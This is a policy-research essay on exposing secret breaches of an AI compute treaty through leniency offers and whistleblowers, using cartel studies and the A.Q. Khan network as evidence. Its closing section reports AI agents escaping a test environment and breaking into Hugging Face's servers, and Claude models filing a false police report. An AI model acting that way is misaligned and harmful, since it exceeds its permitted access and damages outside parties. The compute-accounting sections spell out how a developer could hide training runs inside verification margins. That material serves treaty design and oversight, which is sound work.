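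According to Buccirossi and Spagnolo, a large enough reward removes this danger because the developer can no longer trust a dealer to stay silent after being paid. Intermediate offers seem to be the worst choice. In *The Impact of the Corporate Leniency Program on Cartel Formation* (2005), Chen and Harrington simulated price-setting firms and found that full leniency always made collusion harder, whereas partial leniency could help stabilize it.

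### What happened to cartels

These theories are hard to test because nobody can count undetected cartels. If a leniency program doubles convictions, it may be exposing a larger share of cartels, or there may be more cartels to find. Spagnolo adds that a perfectly successful program would reduce convictions to zero, since no cartel would form.

Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, addressed this problem by working out what each explanation implies for discoveries over time. If the American reform of 1993 helped prosecutors detect cartels, discoveries should rise immediately afterward. If it also deterred firms from forming them, discoveries should later fall as the stock of hidden cartels shrank. Miller tested this on every indictment and information report that the Justice Department's Antitrust Division issued over 20 years and found both the rise and the fall.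 This is probably the best evidence that leniency deters cartels, although other changes in enforcement in the same period could have contributed to the pattern.

European results are more mixed. Steffen Brenner studied the EU's first program, which began in 1996 and left the size of fine reductions uncertain. He found that it drew out information but found no significant deterrent effect. In 2002 the European Commission guaranteed full immunity to the first firm to come forward with evidence before an investigation. Zhou reports that the share of detected cartels in which the Commission received an application before opening its investigation nearly tripled from 24 percent under the old rules.

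Even so, most applicants do not race to confess. Zhou collected 338 leniency applications from the Commission's decisions between 1996 and 2014, and 54 percent came after an investigation had begun. Successive applications in the same cartel were on average 32 weeks apart. Among firms in the main sample that applied, the average wait was 314 weeks, or about six years, counted from when the firm joined the cartel or the 1996 program began, whichever was later. If a partner in a secret training run waited that long to confess, a three-month run could finish long before the confession.

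Zhou's sample also gives a rough check on the thresholds. Of its 458 pairings of a firm with a cartel, 134, or 29 percent, ended in a leniency application. If all the pairings had lasted about six years, that would be roughly 1.4 percent every three months. In the basic example, a rate of 1.4 percent per partner makes silence a bad choice in a group of five, but not in a group of four. The true rate for an undiscovered breach must be lower, because the sample includes only cartels that the Commission punished, and many firms confessed after a raid. At half the rate, it would take a group of about eight to make silence a bad choice.

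Zhou's main finding is that a raid raised the rate of leniency applications in other markets where some of the same firms were colluding. It did not raise the rate in the market under investigation, once other factors were taken into account. Among cartels with overlapping members, 44 percent of applications came within half a year of a raid on a separate cartel. The theory requires this kind of surprise, which could also occur under a treaty. If inspectors search a dealer that supplies several secret clusters, as a chip smuggling network might, participants in the other breaches have new reason to worry about what the dealer will say.

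Leniency applications have since fallen. Lapenta (2023), in *The future of leniency programmes*, a background note for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), reports a drop of 58 percent in OECD member jurisdictions between 2015 and 2021, and of 65 percent across all 51 jurisdictions with complete data. The pandemic was not the main cause, since the average had already fallen by 42 percent by 2019. Applications have recovered somewhat in Brazil, Italy and the EU, though Lapenta thinks it is too early to call this a reversal.

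Lapenta offers several partial explanations, including private lawsuits against firms that confess, the paperwork involved and the risk of penalties in several countries at once. In the model, each of these makes confession more expensive. Another explanation is that authorities that receive many confessions may move staff away from other kinds of detection, which leaves firms with less to fear. In the basic example, if the chance of detection falls from 5 percent to 1 percent, the distrust needed to prompt a confession rises from 4.8 to 8.3 percent. Lapenta doubts the more cheerful explanation that fewer cartels remain to confess, because the available studies suggest that the share of cartels that go undetected has stayed high and stable.

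New leniency programs also start slowly. In the OECD's data, the least active programs average six years old, and the 20 busiest average between 14 and 17. The comparison is not conclusive, since the countries differ in other ways, but it suggests that companies and their lawyers need years to learn to trust the offer. Leniency would probably expose few breaches in the first few years of an AI treaty.

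### What happened in the laboratory

Experiments avoid the problem of hidden cartels because the researcher sees every group. Hinloopen and Soetevent (2006), in *Trust and Recidivism*, had 156 students at the University of Amsterdam play sellers in fixed groups of three for at least 20 rounds. Each student chose a price between 101 and 110. The lowest price won the whole market, and sellers who tied for lowest shared it. Groups could discuss prices only if all three members agreed, and the researchers counted any such discussion as a cartel. In one version, cartels faced a 15 percent chance of detection in each round and a fine of 10 percent of revenue. Another version added leniency, with no fine for the first member to report and half the fine for the second.

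Groups formed cartels in 27 percent of cases without leniency and in 13 percent with it. The share of decisions in favor of a cartel hardly changed, from 65 percent without leniency to 62 percent with it. But with leniency, about a tenth of the students refused every time, and one refusal was enough to block a group. When cartels did form under leniency, 72 percent of members undercut the agreed price, compared with 50 percent without leniency, and somebody reported 78 percent of the cartels. No cartel lasted more than one round, but leniency did not stop the same groups from trying again.

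The penalty in this experiment was mild. Three sellers who shared the market at a price of 110 would each earn 3.33 and risk a fine of 3.67, only slightly more than the gain. Leniency still destroyed the sellers' trust in each other, which is encouraging for a treaty with weak penalties.

But the students had an incentive to report that a supplier to a secret cluster usually lacks. A seller who undercut the others by one point could earn 9 instead of 3.33 and then report the cartel to protect the profit. About half of the students who won the market this way did report, compared with about a third of the rest. A chip dealer has no agreed price to undercut. The dealer could instead take the developer's money, withhold the chips and go to the inspectors, but a buyer can prevent that by paying on delivery. Competing firms may also confess to get their rivals fined, a motive that a landlord does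 not have against a tenant. The laboratory results therefore probably overstate how quickly partners in a treaty breach would report it.

Experiments on rewarding those who report have had conflicting results. In one by Jose Apesteguia, Martin Dufwenberg and Reinhard Selten, paying a bonus for reporting did not reduce cartels any further. Spagnolo suspects that some students misunderstood the rules, since they played only once. *Group size effects on cartel formation*, which compared several kinds of leniency, found that a reward was very effective at breaking up cartels.

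### Does the size of the group matter?

*Group size effects on cartel formation* also compared groups of two with groups of seven, and the larger groups broke up more of their cartels. This is the direction the model predicts, since in its basic example the threshold falls from 4.8 percent per partner with two parties to 0.8 percent with seven. Spagnolo describes a 2005 experiment by Yasuyo Hamaguchi and Toshiji Kawagoe that reached the same conclusion, but criticizes it for placing every student in a cartel from the start, which meant it could not measure deterrence. That design does suit the narrower question of whether a partner in an existing breach will report it.

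In Zhou's data, firms in smaller cartels were more likely to apply for leniency. This doesn't show that smaller groups are more likely to be exposed, because it is a rate per firm and the treaty's inspectors need only one report. If exactly one member of every cartel confessed, the rate per firm would be 50 percent in a pair and 10 percent in a group of ten, although both cartels would be exposed. The figure is also a simple average that does not adjust for other differences between large and small cartels.

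A large group can hold together for years if its members have little to fear from the law, because when *F* is zero, silence is worth *b* however many partners there are. Imhof and colleagues describe a cartel of 17 road builders in the Swiss canton of Ticino that rigged nearly every contract from January 1999 to March 2005. It had a written agreement of thirteen articles and compulsory weekly meetings, and it raised prices by at least 45 percent. Members who broke the agreement risked losing their supply of asphalt, which came mostly from plants that members owned. Swiss law did not provide for fines on a first offense until April 2004, and then gave existing cartels a year to stop. The Ticino cartel ended just before that year was up.

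The asphalt case also shows how a group can punish a member that leaves. A chip dealer that depends on one large buyer, or a cloud firm that depends on one supplier, is in a similar position to the road builders. In the model, a party that is dependent in this way loses more by confessing.

Enforcement may affect group size. Bos and Harrington (2014), in *Competition Policy and Cartel Size*, find in a theoretical model that a competition authority makes the largest stable cartels smaller, because some small firms that would otherwise have joined stay out. A treaty violator who fears confessions has the same reason to use fewer partners. A leniency offer could therefore succeed without producing any confessions, by forcing violators into slower or more expensive arrangements. It could also leave inspectors facing mainly small groups, against which leniency works worst.

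### Weak penalties and a very large prize

The truck manufacturer MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by being the first member of a European cartel to confess (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026, *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*). Few participants in a treaty breach could lose that much. A small trading firm can close and leave its fine unpaid, so it can lose only what it owns. In the table, cutting the penalty from 100 to 20 raises the threshold from 4.8 to 31 percent. Prison for the firm's directors, as in American cartel cases, would make up much of the difference if the directors live in a country that would prosecute them.

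The prize is a harder problem, and it differs greatly between the parties. A landlord earns rent, while a developer that completes a forbidden model may expect enormous profits, or expect to become too important to punish. If the developer's gain is 1,000 and the other numbers stay the same, it does better to keep quiet until the chance that someone else will report the breach reaches 91 percent.

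This changes what the count of parties means for the rented cluster, which has two, the cloud firm and the developer. The cloud firm has a modest gain and a lot to lose, but the developer will almost never confess. The cloud firm therefore has hardly more to fear than a lone offender, and immunity alone gives it little reason to report. In the bought arrangement, the offer reaches the developer and three trading firms. Each trading firm has two partners that might plausibly confess, and silence is no longer worthwhile if each of those two has a 2.4 percent chance of confessing. To judge whether distrust will lead a party to report, a designer should therefore leave out of the count any party whose stake is so large that nobody expects it to report. The developer should still be able to apply for leniency.

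Each trading firm also has to know that the others exist. A dealer that believes it is the only supplier worries only that the developer will report the breach. Until inspectors find the breach, they cannot tell dealers who the other suppliers are, but they can publicize how many firms took part in past cases and how many confessed. That may persuade a dealer that it is probably not the only supplier.

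Rewards suit this situation better than immunity does, because they can work even when the partners trust each other. In the basic example, a reward of more than 5 makes confession the better choice for a firm that trusts its partners completely. If the penalty is only 20, the reward has to exceed 9, which is almost the whole gain. A treaty organization could afford to pay a dealer many times the margin earned on a few million dollars' worth of chips. Spagnolo cites his simulations with Buccirossi, in which rewards reduced the smallest fine that deters cartels to less than a tenth of earlier estimates. No plausible reward would tempt the developer, but a single supplier willing to report can expose the breach.

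Large rewards would also attract false reports, so a treaty would need penalties for inventing evidence. Inspectors can often check a claim about an undeclared cluster by visiting the building, which is much easier than verifying a claim made to a competition authority about what two executives said over dinner.

Fear of retaliation can make any of these offers fail. If retaliation for confessing would harm a party by more than *F*, the party does better to stay silent even when someone else is certain to report. A director whose government backs the breach may be in that position.

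## A test on a past case: the A.Q. Khan nuclear network

From the 1980s until 2003, the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan sold equipment for enriching uranium to states that wanted nuclear weapons. Khan ran Pakistan's enrichment project, and most of his suppliers abroad were private firms and dealers. Their business with Libya is a useful test of the counting procedure and the model of reporting because it served a secret breach of a treaty and needed many participants, and because inspectors and courts later reconstructed much of it. No government had a standing offer of leniency for the people involved, so the case can show how such a network collapses but gives only indirect evidence of what an offer would have added.

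### What Khan sold

A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas very fast to separate the lighter kind of uranium, which sustains a chain reaction. Engineers connect centrifuges in groups called cascades, which can produce fuel for power stations or, with different connections, material for bombs. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a member without nuclear weapons must declare such work to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Libya, a member, did not declare its centrifuges.

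Khan's own role was publicly known. *A review of Nuclear Black Markets* (Mian, 2007) recounts that The Washington Post named him in 1979 as an engineer who had left a Dutch enrichment plant with lists of its subcontractors and probably its blueprints. He first bought for Pakistan, with the state's money and approval. He then began to sell, and over almost two decades the network supplied Iran, North Korea and Libya, according to IPI's summary of a 2007 dossier from the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS). The dossier's editor, Fitzpatrick (2007), told the US Congress in *Nuclear Black Markets* that Khan's help let Iran skip many steps in developing enrichment, and that his sales to North Korea led to the breakdown of North Korea's nuclear agreement with the United States.

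The Libyan deal is the best documented. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) traces it from January 1984, when Khan offered centrifuge technology to a senior Libyan official and Libya declined. After a second round of talks, Libya received some drawings and parts in 1991, which it thought poor value. It returned to the network in 1995, and in 1997 it received 20 assembled centrifuges and parts for 200 more. In 2000 Libya ordered 5,000 of a more advanced model, and later raised the order to 10,000. Parts for these began to arrive in large quantities in December 2002, but the rotors never came, so Libya could not assemble a complete machine from the parts.

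### Counting the participants

The breach examined here is Libya's undeclared nuclear program from 1997 to 2003. The table lists its main inputs and the people or firms that supplied them. Most of this information comes from *Urteil vom 25. September 2012* (2012), the judgment in which Switzerland's Federal Criminal Court (Bundesstrafgericht) convicted three of the suppliers. The last column shows who had to know the purpose under the strict test.

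| Input | Provider | Had to know? |
|---|---|---|
| Designs and first centrifuges | Khan | yes |
| Orders, payments, coordination | Buhary Seyed Abu Tahir, Khan's middleman in Dubai | yes |
| Valves, test equipment, training | Friedrich Tinner and his sons Marco and Urs, of Switzerland | yes |
| Gas-handling system and piping | Gotthard Lerch of Germany | yes |
| Construction of that system | partners in South Africa | yes |
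| Centrifuge parts | Scope, a company in Malaysia | no |
| Centrifuge parts | workshops in Turkey | no |
| Electronic control system | a Swiss engineer | no |
| Shipping | owner of the cargo ship BBC China | no |
| Banking | Marco Tinner's bank | no |
| Site, staff and money | Libya | yes |

That makes thirteen names, counting the three Tinners separately, and a full list would be much longer. IAEA inspectors traced the equipment to entities in thirteen countries. *Understanding Clandestine Nuclear Procurement Networks* (Fitzpatrick, 2007), a talk to the agency's Scientific Forum, estimates that at least 30 foreign companies and middlemen did business with Khan over his career.

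Eight names remain after removing the parties that did not have to know. Some of those removed may well have guessed. Tahir told investigators that every contractor knew the parts were for Libya's centrifuges. But *Nuclear Black Markets*, written testimony to Congress by Albright, a physicist who has studied the network for many years, describes a company that made a centrifuge component without suspecting anything. In 2012, Swiss prosecutors punished the engineer who designed the control system with a fine and a suspended penalty. He had maintained that the system was for civilian use, and a court later acquitted him, Swissinfo reported. Prosecutors and judges with years to study the evidence disagreed about him, so inspectors working quickly should expect to classify some parties wrongly.

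The eight people named count as six decision-makers, because the Tinners worked as a family through companies that Marco managed. Khan counts separately from Pakistan's government, since Fitzpatrick judges that the Libyan sales were almost entirely private business beyond the state's control. Whether Tahir counts separately from Khan is harder to decide. He coordinated the suppliers at Khan's request, and the Swiss court called him Khan's right hand, but he ran the daily business himself and could have gone to the authorities alone.

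An offer of leniency would have reached at most four of the six parties: Tahir, the Tinners, Lerch and the South African partners. Libya was a state, so it did not face prosecution. Khan was a national hero, and Pakistan prosecuted nobody. Tahir is doubtful because, as Fitzpatrick notes, the network broke no law in some of the countries it used. The network therefore falls in the class of "few", although it is famous for its size.

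### How the secret came out

The Bundesstrafgericht found that the Tinners had agreed to work with American government agencies and to continue their business as informants, but it did not establish when this began. The charges against them stop at June 18, 2003, because prosecutors assumed in their favor that they were working against proliferation from then on. Swissinfo's *Swiss man secretly helped CIA in nuclear sting* reports that Urs Tinner says he told the CIA in 2003 that Libya was about to receive equipment for a bomb. The CIA has not commented.

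On October 3, 2003, authorities stopped the German cargo ship BBC China on its way from Dubai to Libya. Its cargo was falsely described and included aluminum tubes and other parts that could be used to assemble 2,208 centrifuges. Officials in an Italian port seized most of the cargo but missed some of the parts, which reached Libya on the same ship.

On December 19, Libya renounced its weapons program, and a day later a Libyan delegation briefed the head of the IAEA. In February 2004, Khan admitted on television that he had sold nuclear secrets. FFI (2007), the Norwegian defense research institute, describes the statement as an apology to the Pakistani people. According to RUSI's *The nuclear black market*, Pakistan, under American pressure, also gave information that led to arrests in Europe and elsewhere. In September 2004, South African investigators found eleven containers of uranium-processing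 equipment packed for shipment. German police arrested Urs Tinner the following month.

It remains disputed whether Urs Tinner's information led to the seizure. The court could not decide, because the Swiss government had destroyed the files on the family's work for the Americans. The government said it wanted to keep nuclear weapons blueprints, which the Tinners had obtained through the network, out of the wrong hands. Hirter, a chronicler of Swiss politics, records the allegation that the CIA had asked for the destruction to protect its informants. The Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation, a Swiss parliamentary oversight committee, found in *Fall Tinner* (2009) that the United States had suggested Switzerland could instead hand the blueprints to a state entitled to possess them, with continued access for Swiss prosecutors. The committee concluded that destroying all the evidence was disproportionate.

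The other dispute is over why Libya gave up its program. The Swiss court wrote that the seizure prompted the decision. But when Tony Blair, then Britain's prime minister, announced Libya's decision, he said that the Libyans had approached his government in March 2003, more than six months before the ship sailed. The court itself observed that Libya also had a strong interest in escaping sanctions. The seizure probably made it impossible for Libya to bargain while denying the centrifuges, and so sped up a confession that was already under discussion.

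### Tip, seizure or confession

Someone's inside information very likely led to the seizure. A falsely labeled consignment on an ordinary cargo ship is hard to find by chance, and at least one family of suppliers was talking to American officials by then. This does not prove Urs Tinner's account, since intercepted messages or another informant could have led officials to the same ship.

The seizure by itself would have stopped only one cargo. It did not lead investigators straight to the rest of the network, and the South African containers sat packed for almost a year afterwards. Tahir said the network had considered flying that equipment to Libya but dropped the idea because of the seizure, so fear of discovery did stop a delivery. But none of the people who knew about the containers seems to have raced to tell the authorities.

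Libya's confession exposed much more. Libya gave inspectors more access than the law required, handed over its equipment and weapons documents, and disclosed details of its payments to the network. No single supplier could have exposed as much. The Tinners had no contact with the Libyan government, and the court found that they worked almost entirely under Tahir's direction.

Even Libya's account was incomplete. It first told inspectors that it had turned to Khan's network in 1995. In early 2007, members of the network gave the IAEA information that showed earlier contacts, and Libya then described meetings in 1984 and from 1989 to 1991. The Arms Control Association's *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History* also attributes this correction to the suppliers' information. This is a reason for a leniency program to offer a smaller benefit to participants who confess second or third. Spagnolo's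 models, in which it is best to give the whole benefit to the first to confess, leave out the value of checking one confession against another.

### Why so many people kept quiet for so long

Iran's first contact with Khan came in the mid-1980s, according to Asharq Al-Awsat, so the network sold abroad for roughly 18 years before the seizure. Fitzpatrick puts the number of people publicly identified as having worked with Khan at about 40. If each had independently had a 1 percent chance per year of reporting the network, the chance that all 40 stayed silent for 18 years would have been less than one in a thousand. With four people, it would have been almost one in two.

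The long silence therefore fits the short count better but does not prove it. Forty people who each had a 0.1 percent chance of reporting a year would also have stayed silent about half the time. The calculation also ignores changes in membership over the years. The silence does show that the members reported less readily than the cartel members in Zhou's sample, whose rate of applying for leniency works out to about 5.5 percent a year. Four parties confessing at that rate would have had less than a 2 percent chance of staying silent for 18 years.

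The model of reporting suggests that the low chance of detection and weak penalties were among the reasons. Fitzpatrick told Congress that most countries did not treat export violations as serious crimes, and that an exporter could reasonably think the risk of being caught was minimal.

Suppliers also knew little about one another. Marco Tinner said he had not known who belonged to the network and that Tahir had told him to use code names. Urs Tinner told German investigators that he had assumed the centrifuges were for Pakistan and learned they were for Libya only shortly before the ship's seizure. Both had reason to play down their knowledge, and Tahir contradicted them. But if they were telling the truth, each supplier would have had to worry mainly about a confession from Tahir or Khan, however many other suppliers there were. In that case, judging distrust by the total number of participants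 would overstate how much any one of them felt.

Fear may have mattered as well. The court accepted that Urs Tinner, who worked close to Tahir on secret training, could not have left without risking serious harm to himself. He is also the member who says he talked, so this fear apparently did not keep him silent.

Ordinary businesses that might have raised the alarm had less reason to stay silent, but their doubts did not expose the network. In January 2003, Marco Tinner's bank asked him to explain payments he had received. He forged two orders in response, and the bank took no further action. A leniency offer would not have helped, because the bank had nothing to confess. A duty to report unexplained payments to an agency that knew how to interpret them might have helped.

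### What became of those who talked

American agents paid the Tinners for their help. Marco Tinner said they paid $1 million in cash and $250,000 later. A court-appointed expert traced 22.5 million Swiss francs from Tahir's orders to the family and its companies between 1996 and October 2002, of which about 9.3 million went on to suppliers. How much the family kept is unclear. If prosecutors were right that the Tinners changed sides by June 2003 at the latest, the family may have begun to help only after Tahir's payments stopped. That would match the cartels whose members confess once there is no profit left to protect, but the cooperation may have begun much earlier.

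The money did not protect the Tinners from prosecution at home. Urs Tinner spent more than four years in German and Swiss detention, and Marco more than three. In 2012 a Swiss court sentenced them to 50 and 41 months respectively and gave their father a suspended sentence of 24 months. All three were free to leave because of time served and a plea agreement, as AFP's *Switzerland sentences three in Libyan nuclear case* (2012) reported.

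The judges refused to reduce the Tinners' sentences in return for their help to the Americans. They held that Swiss law rewards remorse only when it is voluntary and unselfish, that working for a foreign intelligence service was itself an offense, and that the Tinners should have gone to the Swiss authorities. The court also confiscated what remained of the American money, about 170,000 francs. The family still got some protection, because the government had refused to let prosecutors bring spying charges and the destruction of the files weakened the case. The judges said they would otherwise have imposed about five years on the sons and considerably more on the father.

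Members of the network who stayed silent often did better than those who came forward. Albright wrote in 2007 that the network had operated in 30 to 40 countries, few of which had prosecuted anyone. Pakistan did not try Khan, but a German court convicted Lerch in 2008, also through an agreed procedure. A supplier who compared these outcomes would have seen little to gain by coming forward, and a real danger in doing so to only one government.

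Libya gained more from its confession, at least for a while. Britain and the United States removed its equipment in 2004, and Washington held the country up to Iran as an example of how to earn relief from sanctions. Then in 2011, Western air strikes helped rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi. A government thinking of admitting to a secret AI program will know about the overthrow as well as the sanctions relief.

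### What a standing offer might have added

The strongest evidence for leniency is that the Tinners, a family inside the network, agreed to inform on it. They were the kind of party that an offer of leniency is meant to reach, because they faced up to fifteen years in prison under Swiss law, knew the man who ran the business, and had drawings, invoices and bank records.

But the Tinners' deal with the Americans differed from a leniency program in three ways. It was secret, so it gave nobody else a reason to confess first. It included cash, so we can't tell from this case whether immunity alone would have been enough. And the Americans wanted the Tinners to keep trading, because an active informant could reveal the next shipment. That is a sensible method against a project that takes years, but a training run may be over in three months. An intelligence service that let the run continue in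 order to learn more could find that the developer already had the model.

A public offer might also have reached Lerch or the South African partners, and the months after October 2003 would have been the best time for it. The seizure had just raised everyone's estimate of the risk, and in Harrington's model that kind of surprise sets off a race to confess. But an offer would have needed the agreement of many governments. Swiss prosecutors alone sent 22 requests for legal assistance to 17 countries, and Albright complained that national prosecutors seldom worked together on the case. Under an AI treaty, a confession to any member's authorities should count in every member state. Otherwise an informant could be paid by one state and jailed by another, as the Tinners were.

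### What carries over to AI chips and data centers

Chip dealers could easily copy the network's structure. Khan placed workshops and transfer points in countries with weak export controls, and one middleman handled the orders. If a secret cluster depends on a similar middleman, he is more useful to inspectors than any dealer, and a leniency offer should not exclude him as a ringleader. Weak national laws would also leave fewer parties within reach, as they did in Khan's case.

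IAEA inspectors found that much of the network's sensitive information, including material on weapon design, was in electronic form, and they could not be sure who else had it. A late confession about a trained model would likewise leave inspectors unsure who else had a copy. The model's files may also be dangerous to keep as evidence. A treaty needs an agreed way to store seized models and show them to a court, so that no government feels it must choose between security and a fair trial, as the Swiss government believed it had to.

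Centrifuges and chips differ most in the time and skill they need. Three years after its first big order, Libya still had no rotors. Khan's suppliers had to commission unusual parts, set up workshops and train technicians, and each task brought in people who could talk. AI chips arrive finished, and an experienced team can put them to use within weeks or months, so fewer people need to know about the breach and they have less time to fall out.

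The way chips are produced also gives inspectors an advantage that they lacked against Khan. Precision workshops in many countries could make centrifuge parts, but only a handful of companies make advanced AI chips, and a treaty could record each chip at the factory. Without such records, a seized cargo would be weaker evidence than it was in Khan's case. A German court's expert could say that the Libyan equipment had no purpose other than enriching uranium for weapons. Thousands of AI chips in a warehouse might be meant for a hospital, a search engine or a forbidden training run, and inspectors would need either the records or a dealer willing to talk to find out which.

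## Breaches one AI developer can commit alone

An AI developer that already owns chips can break a treaty alone, whereas Khan's network needed workshops, a middleman and a cargo ship. The developer's chips may all be declared and sit in a building that inspectors have visited, so the breach is in how it uses them or what it reports.

An AI developer can commit any of five breaches alone. For each, the table shows who inside the company would know about it and which outsiders would notice nothing. The staff named come partly from the lists by Baker and colleagues.

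| Breach | Who inside would know | Who outside would see nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Using declared chips for an undeclared purpose | engineers on the secret job, cluster managers, anyone who alters honest work to cover for it, executives who ordered it | chip maker, electricity supplier, satellite analysts |
| Misstating the size of a run | engineers who planned the run, whoever prepares the declaration | chip maker, electricity supplier, customers |
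| Withholding test results | the testing team and the managers who read its reports | customers, suppliers, often outside testers |
| Forbidden algorithm research | perhaps a handful of researchers | everyone |
| Further training of a stored model | engineers with access to the model, cluster managers | everyone, until the model is in use |

Using declared chips for a secret job probably takes the most people, because someone has to run the job and someone has to falsify the records so that honest work seems to account for all the chips' time. The data center looks busy to its electricity supplier whether or not some of the work is secret.

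A developer could understate the size of a training run without another party's help. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a developer planning a run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP could declare 9 × 10^23, just below the banned level, and ask for approval. Outsiders who knew about the run would believe it was legal.

Under a treaty that allows development only if a model passes safety tests, a developer could break the treaty by withholding test results. It could also give outside testers a weaker model than the one it uses, and they would vouch for the wrong model without knowing it. MIRI's *Summary* of its work on verification mentions this risk.

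Forbidden research is the hardest of the five breaches to detect. Scher cites a finding that about half the new methods behind Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than 8 H100-equivalents to develop. The draft treaty lets anyone keep up to 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters of this size. But some ideas can be proven only at large scale, and testing those takes more chips and leaves more traces.

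Further training of a stored model can be quick. The draft bans it above 10^23 FLOP, which 10,000 H100s running at half their rated speed would reach in under six hours.

### Why ownership decides the count

Google is the clearest example of an integrated developer. It designs its own AI chips, runs them in its own data centers and trains its Gemini models on them. Its own departments do the work that another developer would get from a chip company and a cloud company, and the same executives would decide whether any department confessed.

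OpenAI has depended much more on others. Baker and colleagues note that OpenAI, in its GPT-4 paper, thanked Microsoft's cloud division for designing and managing the infrastructure used in training. Anthropic has likewise relied on Amazon and Google for computing power. If a developer like these hid a training run, its host would be a separate company with its own records and reasons to report, though the host might not know what the developer was doing with the rented chips.

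Meta falls between the two, since it trained Llama 3 on Nvidia chips in its own clusters. It counts the same as Google for the five breaches here, because Nvidia doesn't need to know what customers do with its chips after delivery. So who controls the running machines matters more than who designed them. If a developer buys the company that hosts its chips, there is one fewer party that could report a breach, so inspectors would need to count the parties again whenever ownership changes.

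### Checks on declared chips

With no partner to fear, a lone developer can fear only the inspectors and its own staff. The inspectors' main tool would be what Baker and colleagues call compute accounting. They count the hours that the chips ran, estimate how many hours the declared work should have taken, and ask about the rest. The estimate is

hours explained = declared operations / (rated operations per chip-hour × utilization)

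where utilization is the share of a chip's rated speed that goes into useful work.

Suppose a declared cluster of 10,000 H100s runs for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours, and its owner declares that it spent 10^25 FLOP answering users' requests. At 50 percent utilization, this work accounts for about 5.6 million chip-hours. The other 1.6 million would be enough for a training run of 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly three times the draft treaty's limit.

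Utilization is the weak point because it can range from below 1 percent to about 90 percent, depending on the work, hardware and software. If inspectors assume a low figure, each declared job seems to need many hours, and a developer can hide secret work in them. If they assume a high figure, an honest developer with inefficient software cannot account for all its chip time. Baker and colleagues would assume a high figure and offer honest developers technical help in reaching it. Power meters could provide a cross-check, because secret work may make the chips draw more electricity than the declared work needs, or draw it in a different pattern.

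Small breaches can still fall within the margin of error. A run of 10^24 FLOP would take about 8 percent of this cluster's month, and 0.8 percent of the month in a cluster ten times larger. Baker and colleagues designed their checks for uses involving thousands of chips over several months, and accept that outside measurements suit agreements that can tolerate a small undeclared share. Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic, expecting checks on monitored chips to keep working as limits fall because inspectors watch each chip and can shut down the whole site as a last resort. A shutdown would work at any limit, but accounting gets harder as the forbidden run shrinks.

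Accounting also depends on the declared jobs being real, which inspectors could test by repeating parts of them. During training, a developer saves copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints. Inspectors would pick a pair of neighboring checkpoints at random, rerun the training between them on computers that both sides trust, and see whether they get roughly the same result. They could also check that the model has memorized the most recent training data, as a model in training normally does. Only three of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include reruns.

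For stored models, Baker and colleagues suggest requiring a declared training history for any model in large-scale use. A developer that had secretly trained a model further would have to keep it out of large-scale use or invent a history that a rerun of the training would not disprove. The rule would not catch a developer that let only a few of its own researchers use the model.

AI chips could also keep signed records of which code and data produced each model. But Baker and colleagues warn that a chip vendor might collude with the developer, and at Google the two are the same company. Inspectors could instead use equipment separate from the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a gateway, still only a schematic design, that would store timestamped digital fingerprints of all data entering and leaving a data center. Inspectors could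 later ask the developer to show that its declared work matches the fingerprints.

Simpler measurements can distinguish training from other work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites software that recognized training with 95 percent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, though accuracy falls when a developer spreads training over several providers. Scher and Thiergart doubt that such methods would work against a state trying to fool them. They see more promise in slowing the connections between groups of, say, 128 chips, so that the chips could still answer users but could not train a large model efficiently.

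Baker and colleagues expect violators to be able to get around most technical checks until research has advanced substantially. Whistleblower programs need no new technology, so a treaty that started soon would rely heavily on employees to report breaches.

### How the law protects employees who speak up

An American employee fired by an AI company for raising concerns can sue under state law. *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Debevoise, names relevant provisions of the California and New York labor codes. But *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report illegal acts, and that the dangers that worry AI employees often involve no illegal act.

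California closed part of this gap with SB 53, a law that took effect in January 2026. It protects employees who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager, but only if their job is to assess or manage serious safety risks and their employer develops models trained with more than 10^26 operations. An engineer who noticed a secret training run of 10^24 operations might meet neither condition.

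Congress has passed nothing comparable. Saxena (2026) reported in mid-September, in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that none of those bills had reached the House floor. The European Union's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

A treaty would improve the position of employees who report breaches. Once a country writes the treaty's limits into its own law, a forbidden run is illegal, and anyone who reports it to the authorities is an ordinary whistleblower. National laws would still have to let employees report to the treaty's inspectors, since existing laws mostly list domestic authorities.

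Rewards for informants are less certain. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays for tips about violations of securities law, so a tip about a forbidden run would qualify only if the company had misled its investors. The commission's awards fell steeply to $60 million in the 2025 fiscal year, according to Debevoise. A Justice Department pilot program pays informants a share of forfeited money, but only if they had no part in the crime, which would exclude the engineers who know most about a secret run.

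### Recent disclosures

In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a lawsuit against five AI companies, alleges that OpenAI did not discover the break-in until days later. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026), an opinion article by Koch and two fellow critics, says that OpenAI disclosed the break-in only after Hugging Face had announced it, and that it kept another incident quiet for weeks, until outside investigators found it.

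In October, Anthropic published an account of unintended actions its Claude models had taken on real websites. One was a false report to the Philadelphia police, which Irreplaceable Education Fund also lists. This shows that companies sometimes disclose their failings without any promise of immunity. But in these cases an outsider already held evidence, either a hacked company or a police department that had received a strange tip. A forbidden training run on a developer's own chips leaves no outside victim with evidence of it.

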